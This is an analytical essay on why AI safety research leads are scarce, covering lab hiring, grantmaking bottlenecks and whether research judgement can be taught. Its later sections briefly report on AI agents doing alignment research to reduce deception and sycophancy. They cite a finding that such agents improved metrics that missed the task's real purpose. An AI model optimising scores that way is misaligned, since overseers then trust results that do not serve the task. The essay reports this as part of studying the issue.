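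So the labs probably employ a large minority of the leads. That is enough to make hiring much harder for everyone else, but it leaves a good part of the shortage unexplained.

### Moves and resignations in 2026

If the labs had plenty of leads, they shouldn't have to hire them from each other, but at the start of 2026 Anthropic hired one from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Vallone moved to Anthropic after three years at OpenAI, where she had founded a research team called Model Policy. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had run safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, when he left and complained that safety had come second to new products.

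On 3 February OpenAI hired in the other direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Scandinaro, from a safety team at Anthropic, as head of preparedness and called him by far the best candidate. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm and that there wasn't much time to deal with them. Together, the two moves did not change the number of safety leads at the labs.

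Days later Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, resigned. He published a letter saying that the world was in peril and suggesting that it had become hard to make sure principles guided decisions. Scripps News reported no new job for him, so the whole field may have lost him.

Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI became public in July, after earlier exits and team closures at the company. He joined in 2021 and had led safety systems since 2024. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, connects his exit with a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head while it looked for a permanent one, so a rich lab with a well-known vacancy had no permanent successor ready either.

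Late in the summer two researchers left labs for METR. Benton left Anthropic at the end of August. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't demand restraint while it can't see what happens inside these companies. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team about a week earlier but did not announce it until 12 September. He had enjoyed the work, but he thought there was a terrifying chance of immense harm within five years and that the world needed more time. The Indian Express reported in *‘We need more time’* (2026) that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. At METR he planned to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether current remedies are good enough.

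In the same month, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that he accused the companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Of these seven people, Vallone and Scandinaro stayed at frontier labs, and Benton and Engels moved to a nonprofit. Sharma, Heidecke and Coxon are losses to the field only if they don't work on safety elsewhere. Journalists are much more likely to report a resignation with a warning about extinction than a nonprofit researcher's quiet move to a lab, so these seven cases can't show which way most people are moving.

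Benton and Engels show that a nonprofit can hire researchers away from the labs, at least when a researcher is worried enough and the pay is good. Two people are a substantial gain for an organisation of 35. It's less clear that either was a lead. Hubinger managed Benton at Anthropic, and Engels was a research scientist who had joined DeepMind from a doctorate in interpretability, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*.

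### What lab leads do for everyone else

A lead who joins a lab is still useful to the rest of the field. Anthropic's fellows published the work on subliminal learning, and anyone can build on it. DeepMind's interpretability team publishes informal updates on its research, including an investigation of what causes safety-relevant properties in Google's model, Gemini. Hardly anyone outside Google could do that work properly, so nobody would have done it well if every lead had stayed away from the labs.

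Lab leads supervise outsiders too. MATS lists Engels as a mentor from his time at DeepMind. He and Nanda wrote one paper with Daria Ivanova and Riya Tyagi, who did the work as fellows in Nanda's MATS group and are listed first. Nanda supervises eight fellows every six months, more than many small nonprofits could. To that extent, the labs still let the field use the supervision capacity they hired from it. Some of the fellows will later take jobs at labs, but so could people trained at a nonprofit.

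How much lab leads can share depends on their employer, which can tighten its rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish, particularly when their work might expose weaknesses in a product. Much safety research looks for such weaknesses. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing, and the interpretability updates show that it still publishes at least some safety work.

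Publishing and mentoring can't make up for the loss of people who could judge the companies from outside. Massachusetts legislators have considered a bill that would give independent auditors early access to models and the power to question AI firms. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many supporters realise. The labs employ many of the people who have those skills, but a company's staff can't audit it independently, and those who leave to become auditors may still own shares in the company they assess.

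## The view that funding and hiring rules create the shortage

On the third view, many people could lead a small group if somebody paid them to try. Employers and funders rarely do, because they prefer people who will work on an existing agenda and whom a trusted colleague can vouch for. These preferences would help explain why so few people get the chance to become leads. Hiring by the labs doesn't explain that, though it helps explain where existing leads work.

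Marius Hobbhahn made a full case for this view in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), shortly after starting one himself, Apollo Research. He was hiring at the time and thought the applicants could have staffed a handful of further organisations. He guessed that able people outnumbered places by between 2 to 1 and 20 to 1. The lower figure is for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one includes people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He based the estimate on intuition alone and admitted that, as a founder, he was bound to be biased.

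Those ratios mostly concern contributors, but he made a bolder claim about leads. He knew many people who had never led research but who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten people. He expected them to make many mistakes early on and grow into the job. They wouldn't need a great agenda at the start, since a new group could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work while developing its own ideas.

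Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, so a trial would cost at most $1.5 million. If a group failed, its members would have more experience when looking for jobs elsewhere. He thought the trial would take little away from other safety work, because many of these people would otherwise not work on safety at all.

### What employers and funders wanted in 2024

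yams and colleagues started their interviews to check a claim they kept hearing, that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding the field back. They found it only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that needed more leadership time, and even those often needed people skills more than original ideas.

Small organisations had very little use for another Connector, because most of them existed to pursue the ideas of one Connector who had wanted a team. Labs had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. Universities valued Connectors more than labs and small organisations did but still mainly wanted Iterators. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

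Funders of independent researchers said they already had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a few established directions rather than many speculative new agendas. A newcomer with an original agenda therefore had trouble finding either a job or a grant. Most employers would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of good ideas, but it's hard to build that record without a job or a grant.

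One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. The objection is a good one, because an organisation with one founder may have no room for a second even if the field has room for many more organisations. So the interviews show how few openings there were for people with new agendas, but not whether the field had enough of these people.

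MATS responded to the interviews by favouring Iterators when it chose its fellows, because they are easier to identify, train and place in jobs. That makes sense for a programme that wants its fellows to find work. But less than two years later, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable, and MATS suggested that training people to set agendas might be worth more than training them to work on existing ones.

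If a Connector takes five years to develop, someone who got a first chance in 2024 would be ready in 2029. The first and third explanations fit together here, because judgement may well take years to form, but employers and funders decide who gets those years of practice. MATS did expect that experienced Iterators would often do well in a Connector's job, which would reduce the downside of its choice.

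### Why outsiders struggle to show they can lead

yams and colleagues found no reliable early test for a Connector. A few interviewees trusted measures of general intelligence or programming scores. The most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks. Those experts are short of time, and many of them work in communities that are hard to enter. Somebody who already knows people in these communities can have the conversations fairly easily. An equally good researcher on another continent, or in an unrelated company, may never get them.

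Employers use a similar method when they trust a colleague's recommendation more than publications. But only people whose standards employers already know can give a useful recommendation, and they are scarce too. If the field has 60 to 120 leads and each can watch four new people closely in a year, they could vouch for 240 to 480 people, while fellowship programs alone expect to produce at least 2,000 fellows in 2026. The other fellows also have mentors, but employers may not know those mentors' standards.

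Funders also rely on references. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes how grantmakers judge both a project's value and whether the applicant is the right person for it, partly by asking how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant. When grantmakers have an idea of their own, they look for someone in their network to carry it out. One reader doubted that references deserve so much weight, because the people who write them have little incentive to be honest and may never have seen the applicant do anything like the proposed job.

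In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS describes how much contacts matter. He points out that grantmakers often visit shared offices such as Constellation and LISA, which many potential founders can't get into. He thinks he would have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow if he hadn't attended one workshop in the winter of 2021–22. MATS now trains hundreds of people a year. It's hard to know how many others would have built something comparable if they had attended that workshop.

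Experience in other fields doesn't seem to make it easy to enter AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications, so this is only indirect evidence about research leads.

Even a selector with no bias towards friends would miss many good people. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek notes that the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. For a rough calculation, suppose applicants' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their later performance, and both follow a normal distribution. A funder that takes the top 5% by score will then pick only about a quarter of the people who would perform in the top 5%. The average person it picks will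 still be better than about 85% of applicants, so the funder will be fairly happy with its choices and have no easy way to notice the top performers it missed.

The headcount rules that MATS found at some larger organisations add to the problem by keeping out even people those organisations want to hire.

### A few dozen grantmakers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) reports that Coefficient gave the field over $400 million in 2025, a figure Coefficient supplied privately, and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. The article discloses that Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the author.

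80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over 50% of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024, and Zurek thinks its share is probably still that high. The estimate leaves out private grants, which seem to be small, and what labs and governments pay their own safety researchers. A would-be lead who works outside labs and government loses the most likely source of funds if Coefficient refuses. Zurek adds that constraints on Coefficient's position stop it from funding whole groups of projects, however good the projects are.

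Very few people decide where the money goes. Zurek repeats an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Hazell's estimate is a quick, low-confidence guess, and including programme leaders and advisers would raise it. But even if 60 people worked only on giving away Coefficient's planned $1 billion, each would have to place about $17 million in a year.

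Grantmakers can't examine everything they receive. According to 80,000 Hours, one call for proposals can bring in 500 projects, and spending ten hours on each would take one grantmaker about two and a half years. Kim reports that evaluations at Coefficient regularly take months, which is a long time for an applicant who has a job offer. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who left a major lab and started an organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other offers, and the grantmaker involved thought a slower decision would probably have meant no grant.

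In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says he expects a new grantmaker to place more than $30 million in their first year. When Coefficient hires one fewer, he says, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to. It has also closed one of its open calls so that staff can spend more time identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them. That could make personal contacts even more important, since people can't apply for a project they haven't heard about. But Muehlhauser says that much of Coefficient's success with this approach has come from founders outside its immediate networks.

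Readers of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* asked why Coefficient, with so much money, couldn't hire enough people. In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives temporary grantmakers a month or two to investigate and then distributes millions of dollars. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that some groups with funding gaps are waiting for Coefficient to examine them, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard.

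Another reader posted a rejection email in which Coefficient said it had received over 1,500 applications for these same jobs. That number alone doesn't show that good candidates were available, because many of the applications may have been careless. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient won't hire anyone below a high bar, partly because managers don't have time to support weaker staff. Research organisations have the same problem with juniors. One reader suggested that Coefficient hire more managers, but that would help only if it could find good ones.

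### The case for a high bar

Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical funding too much over the previous year or two. But when the organisation tried to find out which opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This counts against the idea that a large supply of obviously good leads is waiting for money. It is weaker evidence about Hobbhahn's candidates, who would need a year to develop an excellent project and so wouldn't have one ready.

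Many people with new agendas also have weak ideas. When yams and colleagues asked one interviewee whether their organisation could benefit from another person with big ideas, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of "idea guys" didn't have good ones. The interviewers had the same worry about the many inexperienced Connectors who applied to programmes like MATS.

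A bad lead does much more damage than a bad contributor. If a lead points five people in the wrong direction for two years, the group loses ten person-years of work. A good lead will usually notice a contributor's mistakes within weeks, but nobody may notice the lead's mistake until the project is over. Hobbhahn is right that the field loses little if the five would otherwise have left, but some of them might have worked for a better lead. This part of his argument becomes weaker the more he succeeds in attracting able people to new groups.

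Some failed grants do harm. 80,000 Hours mentions grantmakers who regret paying for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. In trying to explain why funders had become cautious, Hobbhahn cites Open Philanthropy's large early grant to OpenAI, which became one of the main companies racing to build more capable AI.

Kidd thinks this caution has gone too far, and says grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. He argues that the field could grow quickly and keep its standards by selecting strictly at later stages. A critic in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* replied that rapid growth makes selection harder, because when a field offers money and status, more people learn to look like good candidates, and rejected candidates push for lower standards. The critic also wanted new organisations,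 but only from founders who had shown good strategic judgement by publishing their thinking or by working for a substantial time with a mentor who had it.

Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards every year without much pressure from rejected applicants. That is some evidence against the critic's argument, but it mostly concerns fellows, whose mentors can watch them closely. The argument is stronger for leads, because fewer people above them can tell good judgement from a good imitation of it.

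Kim suggests that funders could make the selection easier by choosing projects and people separately. They would publish detailed plans and ask people to apply to carry them out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something similar. It pays $10,000 for a proposal that it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project, and then helps to find someone who will. This should work well for a project with a clear goal, such as building a particular tool. It helps less in research, where the first results often make the original plan obsolete, so the funder still has to guess who will choose the next plan well.

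### Telling a real shortage from an artificial one

Employers' complaints fit all three explanations, so it helps to look at what happens to jobs, pay, rejected proposals and rejected applicants. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main cause.

| Evidence | Judgement takes years to form | Labs have absorbed the leads | Funding and hiring rules create the shortage |
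|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled senior posts | Posts stay open everywhere, including at labs | Posts stay open mainly outside the labs | Posts stay open despite capable applicants, or nobody creates them |
| Pay | Rises for everyone with proven judgement | Rises first at labs, then at employers that compete with them | Rises for people with trusted endorsements, but not for equally able outsiders |
| Rejected proposals | Few would have succeeded | The best potential applicants are already at labs and don't apply | Many succeed when someone else pays for them |
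| People who were refused | Few lead well in the next few years | Labs hire the best of them | Many lead well elsewhere, or leave because nobody gives them a chance |

Nobody has systematic data on unfilled senior posts, and the individual cases support different explanations. OpenAI had to appoint an interim head of safety even though it could pay more than almost anyone, which fits the first explanation better than the second. Coefficient's unfilled jobs and 1,500 applications seem to fit the third better, but the jobs were mostly in grantmaking, and nobody outside Coefficient can tell how many of the applicants were capable. If the third explanation is right, some jobs are also never created, such as a post for a second Connector in a small organisation, and no list of vacancies would include them.

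More information is available about pay, but it doesn't settle much. METR's top salary for researchers has risen by about 38%, as one would expect if leads are scarce and the labs are competing for them. METR might also have raised it under the third explanation, because it would be bidding for the few people everyone already trusts. Separating these cases would require comparing the pay of leads whose work is equally good but who differ in whether they have well-known references, and nobody seems to have done this.

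The best evidence would be a list of rejected proposals and what became of them. Funders know which proposals they rejected but don't appear to have published what happened next. They learn about the bad projects they paid for because they have to decide whether to renew the grant. When they reject a good one, the applicant usually takes another job and nobody finds out. A grantmaker who learns only from their own grants will therefore tend to become more cautious over time, even if their standard was already too high. 80,000 Hours also warns of the opposite mistake, since other funders may have had good reasons to pass over a proposal.

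Apollo fits the third explanation. Hobbhahn started it before he had a long record of leading an organisation, and by 2026 it was one of the five groups that Alexander thought could use another $10 million. But Hobbhahn got the chance to lead, so his case is only weak evidence about people who didn't.

Kidd reports that MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of mentor applicants for the winter 2026 programme. If it chose about 50 mentors for that programme, roughly 185 people applied, which is more than the 60 to 120 leads estimated from the field's headcount. The field may have many more people who are ready to supervise than that estimate suggests, in which case the shortage of supervisors is partly a shortage of places for them. It is also possible that most of the applicants weren't ready. MATS could check by looking at what the applicants it refused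 have done since, and whether the people they supervised elsewhere did good work.

A funder could also run an experiment by taking 40 proposals that fell just below its bar and funding 20 of them, chosen by lottery. If each group of five received the $500,000 to $1.5 million that Hobbhahn suggested, this would cost $10 million to $30 million, or 1% to 3% of what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026. After three years, outside reviewers could compare these groups with the ones that had just cleared the bar, and the funder could find out what the other 20 applicants had done instead. Twenty groups are too few to reveal a small difference, and three years may be too short to judge some of the research. But if the bar keeps out most of the people who could lead, several of the 20 funded applicants should be leading good work by then.

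## Can research judgement be taught, or only selected for?

More chances to lead will produce more leads only if people get better at leading with practice. If training works, funders should pay for more mentors and longer programmes. If people arrive with most of the judgement they will ever have, the money would do more good spent on finding people whose judgement is already good. Both can be partly true, so anyone setting a budget needs to know how much difference a year of training makes.

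Research taste consists of several skills. MATS Research lists identifying promising directions, scoping projects well and setting priorities without constant guidance. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another, and some are much easier to practise than others.

### The decisions that make up research taste

When people talk about research taste, they usually mean the ability to choose problems. A researcher has to judge whether the answer would matter, whether the group could find it, and whether somebody else will find it first. Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, published his private log of paper ideas, stopping at 2019 so that he could judge them with some hindsight. He pursued only about one in five of the ideas he had thought good enough to write down. That is probably a sensible rate, but it means he never tested most of his choices.

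Predicting a result is a smaller decision that comes up all the time. Before running an experiment, a researcher can write down what they expect to happen and how sure they are, and they often learn the result within days.

Designing a test takes a different skill, which is to find an experiment whose result would differ depending on which explanation is true. Take the owl-loving models from the work on subliminal learning. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that hints of owls leaked into the number sequences and that the effect depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. If hints leaked, a student built on a different base model should pick up the preference too, say with 80% probability. If the effect needs a shared base, the chance is perhaps 5%. The researcher trains such a student and finds no preference for owls. The probability that the effect needs a shared base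 is now:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%

Repeating the original experiment would have been easier but nearly useless. Both explanations predict that it will work again, so the researcher would still have been at 50%. Newcomers run a lot of experiments like this, which can't distinguish between competing explanations.

Then there is the decision to stop, which depends heavily on the order in which people do things. Suppose a project needs a dataset that takes ten days to build, with a 90% chance of success, and also depends on an assumption that the group can check in two days and that has a 60% chance of being right. If the group builds the dataset first, it will spend 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days on average before it either finishes both steps or gives up. If it checks the assumption first, it will spend 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 days. In general, step A should come before step B when

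(1 − p_A) / t_A > (1 − p_B) / t_B

where p is a step's chance of success and t the time it takes. The group should start with whatever is most likely to kill the project per day of work. Many people do the opposite and begin with the part they know how to do, because it feels like progress. A rule like this takes an afternoon to teach. Estimating the 60% takes much longer to learn.

### Why the feedback is so poor

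Feedback on research judgement is also noisy, which makes its slowness matter more. Suppose a researcher with good taste picks projects that succeed half the time, and one with poor taste picks projects that succeed a quarter of the time. Even with this large difference in ability, after ten projects each, or about five years of work, there is a 17% chance that the researcher with poor taste has had at least as many successes. Neither can learn much from their own record, and an employer comparing the two could hire the wrong one.

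A failure is also hard to interpret. An experiment tests only one version of an idea, with one dataset and one set of parameters, so the idea may be sound even if the experiment fails. The researcher has to work out whether they chose the wrong problem or executed the project badly, usually without being able to rerun it to check.

Alignment researchers can't test their methods on the future systems they care about, so they have to learn from substitutes such as benchmark scores. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases in which AI agents did alignment research, and concludes that the metrics the agents tried to improve often failed to capture the purpose of the task. A junior researcher who learns from the same metrics will also learn to improve scores without serving that purpose, and will take the higher scores as a sign of better judgement.

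People also commonly use the opinion of senior colleagues as a proxy for research judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is mainly about the dangers of handing alignment research to AI agents. It argues that work nobody can check properly will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, and that the same is true of research by humans, who share systematic biases. If a whole community is wrong about which problems matter, a good mentor will pass the mistake on to the student, and everybody in a position to judge will think the student has excellent taste.

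The case for training is strongest for small, frequent decisions, such as predicting results and designing tests, because people soon find out whether they were right. It is weakest for choosing an agenda, which is the work the field says it can't find people to do.

### Exercises for getting more feedback

Most advice on training research taste tries to replace a little slow feedback from testing ideas with a lot of quicker, less reliable feedback. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) suggests that researchers list research ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10, and then think about and discuss the ideas on which the two disagree. An hour of this might produce ratings for thirty ideas, while testing that many properly would take most researchers more than a decade.

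Another of Olah's exercises would help with Carlini's untested ideas. A researcher who writes down many ideas will eventually see other people publish some of them. Olah admits this can be painful, but the researcher learns how those ideas turned out without having to test them. He also recommends asking other researchers how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and looking for ways in which one's own research community has been wrong. Only the last of these does much to address shared bias.

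Mentors can also help in the middle of a project. A student deciding whether to run experiment A or experiment B can guess the mentor's answer before asking. If the guess is wrong, the student tries to restate the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees that the restatement is right. This takes the mentor a few minutes longer than simply giving the answer, which matters when supervision is scarce, but it takes less time than answering the same kind of question for two years.

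Olah calls his article a rough note, says he is hardly an expert, and offers only his impression that the exercises helped him and occasionally helped people he managed. Some researchers who replied disagreed about mentors. Christian Szegedy said most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and most of his best work came from ideas that everybody had called useless. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and wasted three years are less likely to join the discussion.

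### Scoring ten forecasts

The easiest of these habits to measure is forecasting. Before each experiment the researcher writes down the probability that it will work, having first decided what would count as working. Afterwards they calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, o is 1 if the experiment worked and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of experiments. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The following ten results are invented.

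| Experiment | Forecast | Worked? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 4 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 5 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 6 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 8 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 9 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 10 | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 2.08, so the score is 0.208. That beats saying 50% every time, and it also beats saying 40% every time, which would have scored 0.24. The researcher could have chosen 40% only by knowing in advance that four of the ten would work.

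The forecasts add up to six expected successes, and there were four, so the researcher was too optimistic. Lowering every forecast by 20 percentage points would have improved the score to 0.168. More than half of the error comes from experiments 3 and 5, so the researcher should look at those two in detail. Perhaps both forecasts relied on the same assumption about how the model would behave.

Ten forecasts are too few for the score to mean much. If all ten probabilities had been exactly right, the researcher would still have scored 0.192 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so 0.208 is an ordinary result for a perfectly calibrated person. Detecting a real improvement of 0.04 with reasonable confidence would take about 180 forecasts before the training and another 180 after it. A researcher who runs five small experiments a week could collect 180 forecasts in about eight months.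 Measuring their choice of projects the same way, at two projects a year, would take 90 years for each set of 180.

Researchers can also get an excellent score by running only experiments whose results they already know. A group that uses these scores to compare people should therefore ask everyone to forecast the same experiments.

### The case for selection

MATS, a training programme, made the best-known statement in favour of selection. In its 2024 report, yams and colleagues wrote that the skills to contribute meaningfully usually take years to develop and that the programme's research phase lasts ten weeks, so much of its success depends on identifying the right people. They found it more reliable to pick applicants who were already about 90% of the way there than to start from scratch with someone who learns very fast.

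The interviewees' account of how researchers develop explains why a course can't teach research judgement. Studying and running experiments aren't enough for Connectors, because they get attached to their first ideas and need other people to criticize those ideas. Iterators learn by experimenting and following the field's debates, but some improve slowly and some may never lead a team.

MATS also had little success with compulsory teaching. Fellows who had to attend seminars rated them lower on average than later fellows who could choose. An introductory reading course also got lower ratings when the programme made it compulsory. These ratings reflect what fellows enjoyed or found useful, and nobody measured whether their judgement improved. People who choose to attend a seminar are also likely to rate it higher. Even so, the ratings are not encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach taste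 in a classroom.

But the statement is about what fits into ten weeks. It doesn't imply that judgement is innate, and if the skills take years to develop, people must be developing them elsewhere. Applicants who arrive 90% of the way there may have had unusual talent or three good years with a demanding supervisor, and a selector who sees only the result can't tell which. This makes no difference to MATS, but it matters a great deal for the field, because if supervisors elsewhere did the training, a programme that selects well is using up a supply of people that it does nothing to increase.

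Selection also takes experts' time, because the most trusted way to recognise a Connector is to talk with them for weeks. Some mentors interview more than a tenth of their applicants, which leaves them less time to train people.

### Do good mentors produce good researchers?

If research taste can be taught, students of exceptional researchers should do better than equally able students of ordinary ones. *Birth of prominent scientists* reports that scientists who start out with a highly productive researcher are about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves. This finding is consistent with both teaching and selection, because exceptional researchers also attract exceptional students.

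Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate teaching from selection. They followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with others who had the same visible record at the time, using 11 measures that included citations, publications, number of students and university rank. They argue that students choosing a supervisor would have seen two equally good researchers, so both should have attracted equally good students. On this argument, the future prizewinner had an extra ability that nobody had yet recognised, and could teach it.

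Students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as the student's coauthors and citations, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The adjustment may go too far, because good mentoring probably raises a student's citations, so adjusting for citations removes some of the mentor's effect.

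They also checked whether the two groups of students were alike. Both groups got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, and in a smaller sample they had similar IQ scores. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations, 28 a year compared with 37 for the other group, but they later overtook that group. If this is the effect of learning to choose harder and better problems, a fellowship that follows its alumni for two years would miss the benefit completely, or even find that the best mentors did harm.

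The most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and co-wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem and frame a question, which students can apply to a new subject. Alignment organisations mean something similar by "taste". The finding also suggests that a student who spends years on a mentor's agenda may miss the most valuable part of the training.

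I would not take the 2.1 figure as the effect of mentoring, because a published record describes a person only crudely, and students know much more than that about a potential supervisor.

 

Students with good research judgement may recognise it in a supervisor long before the supervisor wins a prize. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* cites interviews in which most American Nobel laureates said they had chosen their mentors quite selectively. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them won. Mentors also choose their students, and famous mentors can later nominate them for prizes. Randomly assigning students to mentors would remove most of these problems, but Ma and colleagues considered it impossible because it might harm students' careers.

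*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut et al., 2018) found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to success than doctoral mentors among 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science. If training explains this, people keep acquiring judgement well after a PhD. But mentors and researchers also know more about whom they are choosing by the postdoctoral stage, so better selection could produce the same pattern.

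Direct studies of teaching judgement are much weaker. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (Zheng, 2026) describes a semester at Columbia University in which 20 academics and 15 student interns worked on AI projects and mentored each other. Academics reported more confidence afterwards, but respondents were self-selected, there was no comparison group, and Zheng makes no causal claim. Confidence is also a poor measure of judgement, since a researcher can become more confident without getting better at choosing problems.

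### Can experts predict results at all?

Both views assume that experienced researchers have some judgement worth teaching or selecting for. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested one part of that judgement. They gave experts in natural language processing descriptions of two competing methods from the same paper and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks.

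Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics, judged a total of 45 pairs of methods. The majority view among the five was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what chance would give. With only 45 pairs, the true figure could be from about 34% to 64%, so the result rules out great skill at this task but not a modest amount.

Wen and colleagues also took the best expert on each topic and got 60.0%, which they call a ceiling for humans. But they picked the best experts using the same pairs on which they then scored them. If five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the best of them will get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is not evidence that some of these experts had better taste than others.

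The task leaves out much of what researchers do. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, had only written descriptions, and couldn't run a small test first. They also compared methods that somebody had already thought worth trying, so the test contained few of the hopeless ideas that a good lead quickly rejects, and research taste may consist mostly of avoiding such ideas.

The same study offers more encouraging evidence about training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs labelled with the right answers. Its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. A system using the fine-tuned model got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right, seven more than the experts did, although some of that lead could be luck. The system also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which makes it less likely that the model had already seen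 the answers.

So some patterns predict which methods work, and a learner can pick them up from examples. Nobody knows whether a person could do the same. At nine minutes a pair, 6,000 pairs would take about 23 weeks of full-time work, which is less than many people spend on a single project. People may also need far fewer examples than a model does. It would be quick to find out, since 300 pairs would take little more than a week.

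### What automated researchers can do with fast feedback

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom had also worked on the prediction study, compared AI agents' ideas with those of human researchers. The agents, versions of Anthropic's Claude, proposed and tested training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and giving in to users' opinions. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

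In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years of safety work contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents could try repeatedly. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result more as evidence for a division of labour than as a direct comparison of humans and agents. Humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

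An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, did give two human researchers seven days to iterate on four existing methods. That design is fairer, but two people are too small a sample to represent the profession.

The August result mostly shows the value of repeated testing when a benchmark returns results quickly. An agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a lead can afford many wrong guesses, and good first guesses matter less in that kind of work. Somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures anything important, which can't be learned by iterating against it.

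### Randomising the training

A large fellowship could test most of this on its own fellows. All of them would first forecast the results of 100 unpublished alignment experiments and rank a set of short research proposals. Half of them, chosen by lottery, would then spend half a day a week practising judgement. They would score their forecasts, predict their mentors' answers, and work through pairs of old methods with the results hidden. The others would spend that time on their projects. At the end, everyone would take a new version of the test.

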